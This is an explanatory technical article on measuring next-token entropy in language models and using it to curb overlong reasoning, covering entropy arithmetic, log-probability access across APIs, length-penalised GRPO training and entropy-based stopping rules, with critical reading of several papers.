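# Using token entropy to control how long language models reason

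## Next-token entropy and the problem of overlong reasoning

A large language model writes text one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word, a digit or a punctuation mark, and a model's vocabulary usually holds tens or hundreds of thousands of them. At each position, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far. Software then picks one token from that distribution, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Almost all of the probability is on one token after "the capital of France is", but it is spread over many after "one way to begin is". Shannon entropy, which Claude Shannon introduced in 1948, measures that spread with a single number. Since 2025, researchers have used entropy to shorten the long reasoning that many models write before they answer a question.

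Those passages come from reasoning models, which are language models trained to write a long reasoning trace (also called a chain of thought) before the final answer. A special end-of-thinking marker separates the thinking phase, when the model writes the trace, from the answer phase. DeepSeek's developer guide, *Thinking Mode*, describes a typical arrangement in which the model writes the trace to make the answer more accurate, and the programming interface (API) returns the trace and answer in separate fields.

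The accuracy takes extra time and money. Each token takes one run of the network, and the runs for a single response must happen in sequence, so a trace ten times as long takes roughly ten times as long to write. Providers charge by the token, and OpenAI counts reasoning tokens as well as visible ones towards a response's output limit. In DeepSeek's API, that limit is 8,000 tokens by default without thinking and 64,000 with it. In *PEAR* (Huang, Lu and Zhang, 2025), Qwen3-8B, an Alibaba model with downloadable weights, averaged 2,335 tokens per problem on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and 14,977 on the 2024 AIME, an American competition for strong high-school students. Long traces also fill up the context window, the maximum amount of text a model can take in at once.

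Some of this length is necessary. The rest is overthinking, meaning reasoning that continues after it has stopped improving the answer. A model may reach the right result, write "wait", check the result, check it a second way and then restate the whole argument. Providers offer an effort setting as a coarse remedy, and OpenAI notes that lower effort can give faster responses with fewer reasoning tokens. But the user has to choose the setting before anyone knows how hard the question is. Halfway through a trace, nobody can see directly whether the next thousand tokens will change the answer. Entropy is attractive here mainly because it takes almost no extra computation, since the model has already computed the probabilities.

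### Entropy, surprisal and the number of options

Token entropy is the Shannon entropy of the distribution over the next token at one position. Huang and colleagues write it for position $t$ as

$$H_t = -\sum_{i=1}^{|V|} p_i^{(t)} \log p_i^{(t)}$$

where $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary and $p_i^{(t)}$ is the probability of token $i$ at that position. If one token has probability 1, the entropy is zero. It reaches its maximum when all tokens are equally likely.

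If only two tokens are possible, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.9 × 0.105 + 0.1 × 2.303, or about 0.33. With four equally likely tokens, it is the logarithm of 4, or about 1.39. These figures use natural logarithms, so they are in nats. Logarithms to base 2 give bits instead. One nat is about 1.44 bits, so the two entropies are about 0.47 and exactly 2 bits. A cut-off such as "stop when entropy falls below 0.5" is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies the unit.

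Raising $e$ to the power of the entropy in nats gives the perplexity, which can be read as the effective number of options. Four equally likely options give a perplexity of 4. Two options with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 give 1.38, which matches the intuition that the model has only slightly more than one effective option.

Entropy is easy to confuse with surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability of the sampled token. Entropy is the average surprisal of all the possible tokens, weighted by their probabilities, so it doesn't depend on which token is sampled. In the two-token example, the surprisal is 0.11 nats if the likely token comes up and 2.30 if the unlikely one does, while the entropy is 0.33 either way. A position with low entropy can therefore still occasionally produce a token with high surprisal.

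The more important confusion is between token entropy and uncertainty about the final answer. A model may split its probability evenly between "So" and "Therefore" at the start of a sentence, which gives an entropy of 0.69 nats, but the choice doesn't affect the answer. A model can also be nearly certain of almost every token in a trace and still reach a different answer on another run, because one early choice led to different reasoning. Measuring uncertainty about the answer requires sampling many traces and comparing their answers. If seven of ten give 12 and three give 15, the entropy over answers is 0.61 nats. Token entropy takes less compute to measure, and researchers who use it to control reasoning assume that it is a good enough guide to uncertainty about the answer, or at least to whether a stretch of text contributes to the answer. They disagree on how to interpret it. *Demystifying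 Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) lists papers that recommend deleting the low-entropy parts of a trace and papers that recommend keeping them.

### Computing it, and who can

Entropy is defined as a sum over the whole vocabulary, which someone running the model on their own hardware can compute in full. Inference software often returns much less, typically only the log-probabilities ("logprobs") of the most likely tokens. *Demystifying Entropy-based Selection* uses the 20 most likely tokens at each position because of limits in vLLM, a widely used program for running models. It rescales their probabilities to sum to 1 and computes the entropy of the result.

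The shortcut gives nearly the full entropy when the top few tokens hold almost all the probability, but a much lower value when a long tail holds some of it. In an artificial case where one token has probability 0.9 and a thousand others share the remaining 0.1 equally, the full entropy is 1.02 nats and the top-20 version is 0.02. The top-20 version also can never exceed the logarithm of 20, about 3.0 nats, however spread out the distribution is. So thresholds from a paper that used one method do not transfer to the other.

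Temperature also changes the entropy. It divides the model's raw scores before they become probabilities, so a temperature below 1 sharpens the distribution and one above 1 flattens it. At temperature 0.6, the 0.9 and 0.1 split becomes roughly 0.975 and 0.025, and the entropy drops from 0.33 to 0.12 nats. At temperature 2, the split becomes 0.75 and 0.25, and the entropy rises to 0.56. Four equal options stay at 1.39 nats at any temperature. Another setting, top-P, discards unlikely tokens before sampling. In an example from Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters*, tokens A, B and C have probabilities 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and a top-P of 0.5 leaves only A and B as candidates. Entropy computed after such a cut is lower than entropy computed from the model's original distribution, usually by a lot at positions where the model is undecided.

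All of this requires access to token probabilities, which most large providers do not give for reasoning text. DeepSeek is the exception. Its *Chat Completions API* lists log-probabilities for reasoning tokens separately from those for the answer, with up to 20 alternatives per position and a placeholder of −9999 for any token outside the top 20. This access is recent, since an older DeepSeek guide, *Reasoning Model*, listed log-probabilities among the unsupported parameters.

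OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, by contrast, tells developers to remove the log-probability parameters from any request with a reasoning effort other than "none", and GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not offer "none". Developers can call Anthropic's Claude models through OpenAI's client software, but according to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, this route ignores requests for log-probabilities and leaves the thinking out of the response. Anthropic's own interface can return a summary of the thinking, but this doesn't help someone who needs the original tokens. According to xAI's *Inference API*, models from grok-4.20 onwards silently ignore the log-probability parameter.

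Google's tutorial *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning* explains how to request log-probabilities with up to 20 alternatives per step. Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro return an error instead, which one developer posted in the forum thread *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*. When J_Kvt asked on the same forum, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, whether this was a bug, the reply was that the 3.X models intentionally no longer return log-probabilities. Alibaba returns them for some of its Qwen models, with at most five alternatives per token, but not for text from the thinking phase, according to Alibaba Cloud's Chinese-language reference page, *OpenAI Chat API 参考*.

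Outside researchers cannot measure the token entropy of a GPT-6 Astra trace, so most experiments use models with downloadable weights, such as Qwen3, the smaller DeepSeek models, OpenAI's gpt-oss and Google's Gemma. These are weaker than the models most people pay for, and only the companies that run the stronger models can check whether the results carry over to them.

### The curve that any method has to beat

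A prompt that asks the model to reason briefly already shortens traces quite well, so an entropy-based method has to do better than such a prompt.

Lee, Che and Peng (2025), in *How Well do LLMs Compress Their Own Chain-of-Thought?*, tried 31 different instructions on models including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B, over three sets of 500 mathematics problems. Some instructions set limits ("use at most *k* words", with *k* up to 100). Others changed the style, for example by asking for bullet points only, for no proper grammar or for a response in Chinese. For each instruction they recorded the share of problems solved and the average number of tokens. These are some of their results on MMLU-Pro Math, a multiple-choice benchmark, as accuracy and average tokens:

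| Instruction | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only give the final answer | 42%, 10 | 48%, 8 | 43%, 20 |
| Think step by step | 81%, 586 | 81%, 324 | 74%, 552 |
| Be concise | 80%, 415 | 78%, 227 | 77%, 443 |
| Only bullet points | 75%, 185 | 76%, 167 | 70%, 194 |
| Only numbers or equations | 79%, 222 | 77%, 130 | 63%, 304 |
| No proper grammar | 79%, 189 | 77%, 173 | 68%, 217 |
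| Respond in Chinese | 75%, 326 | 76%, 311 | 74%, 363 |

Reasoning clearly helps, since accuracy nearly doubles between the first row and the second. Much of the text is unnecessary, though, as GPT-4o loses only two points of accuracy when it drops grammar and two thirds of its tokens. When Lee and colleagues plotted accuracy against length, almost all 31 instructions fell close to one curve. They concluded that the length of a trace matters far more than its style.

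The curve is a tendency with exceptions. GPT-4o does worse in Chinese with 326 tokens than in broken English with 189, and Llama is 7 points worse with numbers only than with bullet points despite using over 50% more tokens. Lee and colleagues found the fit better for stronger models and easier problems, and they expect it to hold only for reasonably informative text, not, for example, blank space. They tested ordinary chat models that wrote a few hundred tokens. Reasoning models write thousands, and probably have more padding that could be cut.

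Lee and colleagues' explanation is that each question has, for a given model, a minimum number of tokens $\tau$, called its token complexity, and that the model answers correctly exactly when its response is at least that long. On one sample problem the threshold was about 53 tokens, and 29 of the 31 instructions fitted the rule. Across models and benchmarks, the best threshold for each question classified between 90% and 97% of outcomes correctly. This result somewhat overstates the support for the hypothesis, because they chose each threshold using the same 31 outcomes on which they scored it, and a question that the model always gets right, or always gets wrong, necessarily fits some threshold perfectly. It still seems safe to say that questions differ a lot in how much text they need.

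If so, reasoning can be improved by fitting its length to each question. On the MATH-500 benchmark, GPT-4o used an average of 635 tokens per problem when it thought step by step and 505 when it was asked to be concise. Lee and colleagues calculate that the average would fall to 172 if the model used only the minimum needed for each problem. A method that shortens every trace by the same proportion follows the same trade-off between length and accuracy as a "be concise" prompt, so it offers no advantage over the prompt. Entropy is useful if it helps to find each question's minimum or to identify padding in a trace. To show that it does, an entropy-based method must be more accurate than a cruder method at the same length.

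### Length penalties and GRPO

The other way to shorten traces is to train the model again with reinforcement learning. The model answers practice questions, a program scores each response, and training raises the probability of responses that scored well. The score is the reward, and for mathematics it is usually 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. The obvious modification is to subtract something for length:

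$$R = \mathbf{1}\{\text{correct}\} - \lambda L$$

where $L$ is the number of tokens and $\lambda$ sets how much each one costs.

The problem with this formula is that $L$ counts tokens whether or not the model needed them. If $\lambda$ is 0.1 per thousand tokens, two correct responses of 3,000 tokens each get a reward of 0.7. In one, the model may have needed all 3,000 tokens to work through a list of cases. In the other, it may have had the answer after 1,500 and used the rest to recheck it. Training on this reward discourages the case analysis as much as the rechecking.

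A single $\lambda$ also penalises length equally on easy and hard questions. If a hard problem takes 9,000 tokens and the model then gets it right half the time, the expected reward is 0.5 − 0.9 = −0.4. A 200-token guess that is right one time in twenty earns 0.05 − 0.02 = +0.03, so training favours guessing. Lowering $\lambda$ to 0.02 fixes this case, since the expected rewards become 0.32 and about 0.05, but it also makes the penalty for wasted tokens on easy problems much weaker.

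It is less clear how much damage this does in practice. Huang and colleagues compared their method with a length-based one, Aggarwal and Welleck's Length-Controlled Policy Optimization, which rewards a model for being correct and for keeping to a user-specified length. On a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, it cut the average response on AIME problems from 8,843 tokens to 5,358 with no loss of accuracy, but raised the average on the grade-school problems from 1,496 to 2,149. Longer answers to easy problems are the opposite of what a method for removing overthinking should produce, but roughly what one would expect from a target that ignores difficulty. On Qwen3-4B, it shortened responses by 40.6% overall and accuracy rose slightly, while on Qwen3-8B accuracy fell by 2.68 points. This is only one comparison, by researchers with a competing method, but it suggests that length-based training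 performs respectably.

Most of the training methods that use entropy start from Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that Shao and colleagues published in 2024. Older algorithms train a second network, the critic, to estimate how good a response ought to be. GRPO has no critic and compares responses with each other. For each question it samples a group of $G$ responses, scores them, and gives response $i$ the advantage

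$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

which is how far its reward lies above or below the group's average, in standard deviations. A positive advantage makes training raise the probability of the response, and a negative one makes training lower it.

If a model gives four responses to one question, three correct and one wrong, the rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0. Their mean is 0.75 and their standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct response gets an advantage of +0.58 and the wrong one gets −1.73. Suppose the correct responses are 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 tokens long and the wrong one is 1,000. With the length penalty of 0.1 per thousand tokens, the rewards become 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and −0.1, and the advantages become +0.90, +0.64, +0.13 and −1.66. Training still discourages the wrong response most strongly, but it now barely reinforces the longest correct one.

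When all four responses are correct, dividing by the standard deviation gives a small penalty the same effect as a large one. Without a penalty, the rewards are identical, so every advantage is zero and the question has no effect on training. With a length penalty, responses of 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 tokens get advantages of +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, whether $\lambda$ is 0.1 or 0.001. Training then makes the two longest responses less likely, even though they are correct.

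This is a partial defense of the plain penalty. With a small $\lambda$, the penalty pushes strongly for brevity on questions the model always solves and weakly on questions it sometimes misses, so it adapts crudely to difficulty. The pressure on an easy question also continues until the responses get short enough to start failing.

Training then updates the model by maximising an objective over all tokens in the group. For token $t$ of response $i$, let $\rho_{i,t}$ be the probability of that token under the model being trained, divided by its probability under the version that generated the response. In the version that Huang and colleagues give, that token contributes

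$$J_{i,t} = \min\big[\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)A_i\big]-\beta D_{\text{KL}}$$

and the objective for one question is the average of $J_{i,t}$ over the tokens of each response, averaged again over the $G$ responses. Raising $\rho_{i,t}$ increases the objective when the advantage is positive. The clipping removes the incentive to go further once the probability has moved by a fraction $\epsilon$, say 20%, in a single round, which keeps one lucky group from distorting the model. The last term, weighted by $\beta$, holds the model close to a reference version of itself.

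The advantage $A_i$ in this formula has no token index, so every token in a response gets the same advantage. When a response scores well, training reinforces its padding along with the step that solved the problem.

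## Where entropy rises in a reasoning trace and how it tracks length

Entropy could help identify padding if it rose where padding begins, or if traces with more padding had higher entropy. Researchers looked for both patterns in models before modifying them, and most of the methods in later sections build on what they found.

### A few tokens hold most of the entropy

Most tokens in a reasoning trace have very low entropy. *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Language Models via Reasoning Path Deviation Monitoring* (Guan, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured the entropy of 45.9 million tokens from three small DeepSeek models on seven datasets. The 60% of tokens with the lowest entropy contributed almost nothing to the total. The average entropy of a trace therefore depends mainly on its few high-entropy tokens, and the paper treats the average as a rough count of them. For example, if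 5% of tokens average 2 nats and the rest average 0.02, the average for the trace is 0.12. Doubling the share of high-entropy tokens to 10% raises it to 0.22.

The tokens that contributed most were mainly transition words (standard examples are "wait", "but" and "alternatively"). Guan and colleagues compared only complete English words, leaving out symbols and word fragments.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning*, found much the same in a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on MATH-500. They marked the 5% of tokens with the highest entropy in each trace and kept a stretch only if most tokens in a five-token window were marked, which removes isolated spikes. The most frequent words in the remaining stretches were hedges ("maybe", "perhaps", "seems") and signs of self-correction ("wait", "check", "hold"), with few mathematical terms. *Where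 Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (2026) lists word endings, code fragments and parts of formulas as typical low-entropy tokens, though some low-entropy tokens in its examples are confident mistakes. Digits in mathematical text also typically have low entropy.

It is easy to read too much into these lists. At the start of a sentence, the model could continue, check its work or conclude, and it could word each of these in several ways, so entropy is likely to be high there whether it samples "wait" or "so". Jiang and colleagues counted the words inside high-entropy stretches, but they did not report what share of all the "wait"s fell there or how ordinary sentence openings compare.

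Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025) report in *ARES*, a study of models that take both images and text, that entropy is often high at punctuation and function words, where little depends on the choice, and can be very low at "but" or "however" even when the argument really turns there. Averaging entropy over a window of 4 to 8 tokens identified the important positions better than using single tokens, while windows of 16 to 32 diluted the signal. However, the counts of high-entropy tokens in *ARES* include only words from a list that a GPT model had judged relevant to reasoning, so they can't be independent evidence that high-entropy tokens are reasoning words.

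AI agents, which alternate between writing and using tools, show a similar pattern on a larger scale. In *Watermarking LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026), entropy tends to spike at the start of each action and fall as the action proceeds. The pattern is clear on software tasks and weaker on factual questions, where long web pages in the record keep entropy high throughout. Entropy seems to peak where the text could go several ways, and "wait" is one of the words that appear there.

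### Cutting the trace at a high-entropy point

Jiang and colleagues then tested whether the text after these points matters. They split each finished trace into segments at several high-entropy points, removed segments from the end, and had the model answer from the rest. With the whole trace, the model solved 92.8% of the MATH-500 problems. Without the last segment, it solved 92.6% and used 26.8% fewer reasoning tokens. Without the last four, it used 67.4% fewer tokens, and accuracy fell by 8.6 points.

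On 500 problems, 0.2 points is a net loss of one correct answer, so on average the last quarter of the reasoning added almost nothing to accuracy for this model on this benchmark. Discarding three more segments saved another 40.6% of the tokens but reduced the number of correct answers by about 42.

This is good evidence of overthinking, but weaker evidence that entropy locates it. Jiang and colleagues did not include a random baseline of same-sized cuts at arbitrary paragraph breaks. Those cuts might do about as well if the model has usually solved the problem before the last quarter of its trace. Jiang and colleagues also chose the points from finished traces. A rule that runs while the model writes can't do this, because it can't know which points will be in the top 5% of the whole trace or which of those will come last.

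Late reasoning can also do harm. Guan and colleagues describe a geometry problem on which the model reached the correct answer, then made a small calculation error while checking it. The error contradicted the problem's conditions, and the model looped, repeatedly writing "wait", until it failed.

### The gap between the thinking phase and the answer phase

Huang and colleagues found that average entropy was consistently higher before the end-of-thinking marker than after it. They interpret this as exploration followed by commitment, and they later build a training reward on it. A more mundane explanation is that much of the answer restates the result and working already in the trace, which the model can see.

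The entropy gap between the thinking and answer phases affects any comparison of length with entropy averaged over the whole response. Suppose the thinking phase averages 0.4 nats and the answer phase 0.1, and the answer is always 500 tokens long. A response with 1,000 thinking tokens then averages 0.30 nats, and one with 10,000 averages 0.39. The longer response has a higher average only because the low-entropy answer makes up a smaller share of it.

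### Entropy and length across models and questions

The best-known evidence that entropy tracks length comes from Huang and colleagues, who averaged entropy over all the tokens each model generated, including the answer. Models with higher average entropy wrote longer responses, most clearly among models of different sizes from the same family. Huang and colleagues show this in a plot and give no correlation coefficient. Each point in the plot is a model, so it can't show whether a single model has higher entropy when it writes a longer trace. Training alone could produce the pattern, because it affects both how sharply a model's probabilities concentrate and how much the model writes.

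Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ETR*, looked instead at how entropy changes within a trace, and they use the result to design a reward for falling entropy. They split each trace into steps at the blank lines, took the average entropy of each step and calculated the Spearman rank correlation, $\rho$, between the step's number and its entropy. This statistic compares orderings only. It is −1 if every step has lower entropy than the one before and +1 if every step has higher. Four steps with entropies of 0.9, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.4 give −0.8. On MATH500, with three models, traces with lower $\rho$ were shorter. (*Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models* reports this result the wrong way round, as a link between falling entropy and longer traces.)

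Part of this relationship could be arithmetic. Many traces end with one or two very predictable steps that restate the answer. If a trace's entropy had no trend except that its last two steps were the lowest, $\rho$ would average −0.69 for a six-step trace and −0.06 for a hundred-step trace. Short traces would then appear to "converge" because their endings make up a larger share of their steps. An opening that restates the question is also predictable and would push $\rho$ the other way, so the size of the net effect is unclear.

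The more serious problem is that harder questions can raise both entropy, because the model has several plausible approaches, and length, because it needs more steps. Suppose that easy questions produce traces of about 1,500 tokens averaging 0.2 nats, that hard ones produce traces of about 9,000 tokens averaging 0.35, and that entropy and length are unrelated among traces for the same question. Entropy and length would then correlate strongly across all the traces, but lowering the entropy would not shorten any of them. Xiong and colleagues compared traces from across the benchmark and describe no adjustment for difficulty. In the data of Chen and colleagues, responses got longer as problems got harder.

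### Entropy and length within one question

The way to remove difficulty is to sample several traces for the same question and compare them with each other. Jiang and colleagues did this in an appendix. They sampled 16 responses per question from the 7-billion-parameter model and compared each longer correct response with the shortest correct one in its group. These are the average differences in entropy, longer minus shortest:

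| Benchmark | Mean token entropy | 90th-percentile token entropy |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | +0.066 | +0.160 |
| AIME 2024 | +0.031 | +0.092 |
| AMC | +0.056 | +0.133 |

This is the strongest evidence of the group, because every comparison holds the question and the correctness of the answer fixed. All six differences are positive. The responses include the answer phase, so the arithmetic effect of a constant-length answer explains some of the differences, but probably not most. With the illustrative figures above, extending the thinking phase from 4,500 to 7,500 tokens raises average entropy by only 0.01.

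The differences are averages without any measure of spread, from one model on competition mathematics. They also don't establish whether higher entropy causes longer responses or the reverse. The longer responses may be the ones in which the model rechecked its work, which is where words like "wait" and "maybe" occur. In that case, entropy would be a reasonable marker of rechecking, but reducing it would not necessarily shorten the trace.

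Higher entropy also accompanies wrong answers, which complicates the use of entropy as a marker of waste. In *REWIND*, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) sampled 20 responses to each MATH500 question from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model that predates long reasoning traces. On 88% of the 463 questions with both correct and incorrect responses, the incorrect ones had higher mean entropy. Across all responses, mean entropy was 0.371 nats for incorrect ones and 0.177 for correct ones. A randomly chosen incorrect response had higher mean entropy than a randomly chosen correct one about 75% of the time. *ERR+* (2026) reports that the running average of entropy in reasoning models fell more sharply in correct traces than in incorrect ones. That comparison pools different questions, so differences in difficulty may explain some of the gap.

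The signal is much weaker partway through a trace. *ExTra* (2026) took 600 partial traces from hard problems and estimated the value of each one, meaning how likely it was to lead to a correct answer. Within a problem, the correlation between mean entropy and this value was −0.229. Mean entropy predicted value better than all 20 alternative measures, including some with access to the correct answer, but it explained only about 5% of the variation.

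Chen and colleagues found that correct responses to easy problems were shorter and had fewer high-entropy tokens than incorrect ones, while correct responses to hard problems were longer and had more. Removing high-entropy reasoning regardless of difficulty would therefore likely help on easy problems and hurt on hard ones, which is why Chen and colleagues train differently on the two.

### Long traces with low entropy

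A trace can also be long because the model is repeating itself. Its entropy is then low, because a passage that has already appeared a few times is highly predictable. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) reports an extreme case from one run that used token entropy as the training reward. The model collapsed into degenerate outputs of about 8,174 tokens, the maximum length, with an entropy of about 0.007. Its accuracy on programming problems peaked at 15.8% early in training and ended at 8.3%.

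Milder cases occur without such training. *AlphaDiana* (2026) measured Google's Gemma-4-31B-IT on MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of questions with images, in several harnesses (programs through which a model calls tools). Many wrong responses were long and had low entropy when the model answered directly or ran in the harness OpenCode. In another harness, ZeroClaw, wrong responses had higher entropy than correct ones. These figures use only the most likely tokens at each position, which understates entropy where the tail is long, but this is unlikely to reverse the direction in only one harness. Jiang and colleagues say that low-entropy loops were rare in their own samples and that their training method does not address them.

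### The branching model

Jiang and colleagues also try to derive the relationship between entropy and length. They start from the perplexity, $B_t = e^{H_t}$, which is the effective number of options at position $t$. They assume that the model begins a detour there, such as a check or a change of approach, with probability

$$q_t = 1 - e^{-\alpha B_t}$$

where $\alpha > 0$ sets how strongly extra options encourage detours. They treat $q_t$ as constant for the stretch that follows, so the number of detours has a geometric distribution with mean $q_t/(1-q_t)$, which equals $e^{\alpha B_t}-1$. If finishing without detours takes $\ell_0$ tokens and each detour costs $c$ tokens, the expected remaining length is

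$$L_t \approx \ell_0 + c\,(e^{\alpha B_t} - 1)$$

For any $x$ between 0 and 1, $e^x - 1$ lies between $x$ and $2x$. As long as $\alpha B_t \le 1$, this gives

$$c\alpha B_t \;\le\; L_t \;\le\; (\ell_0 + 2c\alpha)\,B_t$$

where the upper bound also uses the fact that $B_t$ is at least 1. Their Proposition 3.1 is a compact form of this: there are positive constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ such that $c_1 B_t \le L_t \le c_2 B_t$. They conclude that the remaining length scales with the exponential of entropy.

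The inequality is correct, but it doesn't support that conclusion. The condition $\alpha B_t \le 1$ limits $B_t$ to between 1 and $1/\alpha$. On that range, any positive, bounded quantity satisfies an inequality of this form for some constants, even one that falls as $B_t$ rises. The proposition would be informative if the constants were fixed numbers close to each other. In the appendix they are $c_1 = c\alpha$ and $c_2 = \ell_0 + 2c\alpha$, so both depend on the model's parameters, and they are far apart whenever $\ell_0$ is large compared with $c\alpha$.

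If $\ell_0 = 500$, $c = 200$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, then $c_1 = 20$, $c_2 = 540$, and $B_t$ can range from 1 to 10. As the number of options grows tenfold over that range, the remaining length given by the formula rises 62%, from 521 tokens to 844. A remaining length of $540 - 20B_t$ satisfies the same inequality with the same two constants, but it falls from 520 tokens to 340.

In the remaining formula, for $L_t$, length rises with entropy because Jiang and colleagues assumed that detours become more likely as options increase. The assumption is plausible for a choice between "Therefore" and "Wait", but wrong for a choice between "So" and "Therefore", which has the same entropy and leads to no detour. The formula also gives a positive chance of a detour when $B_t = 1$ and the language model has no alternative. Jiang and colleagues offer their mathematical model as an interpretation and say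 that their experiments are the main evidence, which seems right.

### The renewal and stopping-time arguments

In an appendix, Chen and colleagues argue that the length of a response, $L$, is nearly linear in its number of high-entropy tokens, $N$. In one argument, they treat the model as switching between two hidden states, a high-entropy "reasoning" state and a low-entropy "verbatim" state. The model can stop only in the verbatim state, where each step ends the response with probability $h$. They prove that, in this model, expected length equals $a + b\,\mathbb{E}[T_R]$, where $T_R$ is the time spent in the reasoning state.

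This follows almost directly from adding up the steps. Length is the time in one state plus the time in the other, and if every verbatim step ends the response with probability $h$, the model takes $1/h$ verbatim steps on average. So $a$ is $1/h$ and $b$ is 1. The substantive claim is the assumption that the number of verbatim steps doesn't grow with the time spent reasoning, and actual traces don't fit it well. If 5% of tokens have high entropy, a 2,000-token trace contains 1,900 other tokens and a 10,000-token trace contains 9,500. Of the 8,000 extra tokens, 7,600 come from the part that the argument holds constant. This comparison assumes that the high-entropy count is a fair measure of time in the reasoning state, which the theorem's second half also needs to assume.

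In a stopping-time argument, Chen and colleagues assume that the probability of ending the response at a given step, $\lambda(H)$, falls or stays level as the entropy $H$ rises. It follows that higher entropy throughout means a longer response, which is reasonable but largely restates the assumption. They also give a numerical bound, $\mathbb{E}[L] \ge \mathbb{E}[N]/\lambda(\theta)$, where $L$ is the response length, $N$ is the number of high-entropy tokens and $\theta$ is the high-entropy cut-off. This bound is false. If every step sits exactly at the cut-off and the stopping probability there is 0.01, responses average 100 tokens, all high-entropy, but the bound requires an average of at least 10,000.

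Their last argument is that the model needs some minimum amount of information about the answer, $I^\dagger$, before it can answer reliably. Low-entropy steps supply at most a small amount $\eta$ each, and high-entropy steps supply at most a larger amount $\iota$. Adding these up and solving for length gives

$$L \;\ge\; \frac{I^\dagger - (\iota - \eta)N}{\eta}$$

The right-hand side falls as $N$ rises. Identifying one of 1,000 equally likely answers takes about 6.9 nats. If $\eta$ is 0.001 and $\iota$ is 0.1, a response with no high-entropy tokens needs at least 6,900 tokens, and one with 50 needs at least 1,950. Chen and colleagues cite this bound in support of a positive relationship, but under it a response with more high-entropy steps could be shorter.

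Their evidence is a plot of a training run in which the number of high-entropy tokens, response length and accuracy all rise together. But they define a high-entropy token as one in the top 5% of its batch. If responses double in length, the number of tokens in the top 5% also doubles, whatever happens to entropy. Counting only words on their list loosens this link a little. A cut-off fixed throughout training, or a count divided by length, would have been a real test.

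## Stopping rules that read the entropy of the reasoning text

Ding and colleagues found that wrong answers tend to have higher entropy, which suggests a simple rule. Let the model write for a while, average the entropy so far, and stop if the average is low. This method is training-free, meaning that it leaves the model's weights unchanged and acts only during generation. It requires a few additions per token, while rules that use a trial answer need extra tokens at every check.

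### Deciding after a first attempt

Sharma and Chopra (2025), in *Think Just Enough*, compute sequence-level entropy, which is the average token entropy of a whole response, in bits, based on the 20 most likely tokens at each position. If it is at or below a threshold $\tau$, their stopping rule returns the answer the model has just given. Otherwise the model keeps reasoning and refines its answer up to three more times. Sharma and Chopra say they measure entropy at the first reasoning step, but a "step" here is a full attempt of up to 8,192 tokens, so the rule can't remove overthinking within the first attempt.

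The experiments used OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b at high reasoning effort, and Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507. The benchmarks were AIME 2024 and 2025, with 30 problems each, and GPQA Diamond, which has 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. The threshold here is the mean entropy of correct first attempts.

| Model | Benchmark | Accuracy, first attempt | Accuracy, four attempts | Entropy if correct (bits) | Entropy if wrong (bits) | Reported saving |
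|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | AIME 2024 | 86% | 93.3% | 0.468 | 0.706 | 36.7% |
| | AIME 2025 | 77% | 90% | 0.475 | 0.580 | 26.7% |
| | GPQA | 71% | 79.3% | 0.576 | 0.728 | 40% |
| gpt-oss-20b | AIME 2024 | 86% | 90% | 0.720 | 0.990 | 36.7% |
| | AIME 2025 | 80% | 86.7% | 0.775 | 0.965 | 40% |
| | GPQA | 62% | 65.2% | 0.864 | 1.025 | 38% |
| Qwen3-30B | AIME 2024 | 70% | 73.3% | 0.244 | 0.447 | 43.3% |
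| | AIME 2025 | 60% | 66.7% | 0.260 | 0.449 | 40% |
| | GPQA | 57% | 70.7% | 0.403 | 0.558 | 50.5% |

Wrong first attempts had higher entropy in all nine cases, by 0.66 to 1.95 standard deviations (Cohen's $d$). Sharma and Chopra summarise the result as savings of 25–50% with no loss of accuracy.

### Four thresholds and their calibration

To set $\tau$, someone runs the model on a few questions with known answers and marks each first attempt as correct or wrong. Let $\mu_c$ and $\sigma_c$ be the mean and standard deviation of entropy among the correct attempts, and $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ the same for the incorrect ones. Sharma and Chopra give four formulas. The simplest, which they call Entropy Mean, is $\tau = \mu_c$. The "information-theoretic" threshold adds a margin that grows with the gap:

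$$\tau = \mu_c + \sigma_c \ln(1+|d|)$$

The "Bayesian" threshold fits a normal curve to each group and takes the entropy at which the two curves cross, which is a root of

$$\frac{(\tau-\mu_i)^2}{\sigma_i^2}-\frac{(\tau-\mu_c)^2}{\sigma_c^2}+2\ln\frac{\sigma_i}{\sigma_c}=0$$

The "scale-invariant" threshold goes part of the way from one mean to the other:

$$\tau = \mu_c + \frac{\sqrt{|d|}}{1+\sqrt{|d|}}\,(\mu_i-\mu_c)\,\max\!\left(0,\,1-\frac{\sigma_c}{\mu_c}\right)$$

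For Qwen3 on AIME 2024, where the standard deviations are 0.094 and 0.114 bits and $d$ is 1.95, these are 0.244, 0.346, 0.346 and 0.317 bits. The crossing point minimises errors only if correct and wrong attempts are equally common, but 70% of Qwen3's first attempts were correct. Using it also assumes that stopping on a wrong answer is no worse than continuing when the answer is already correct.

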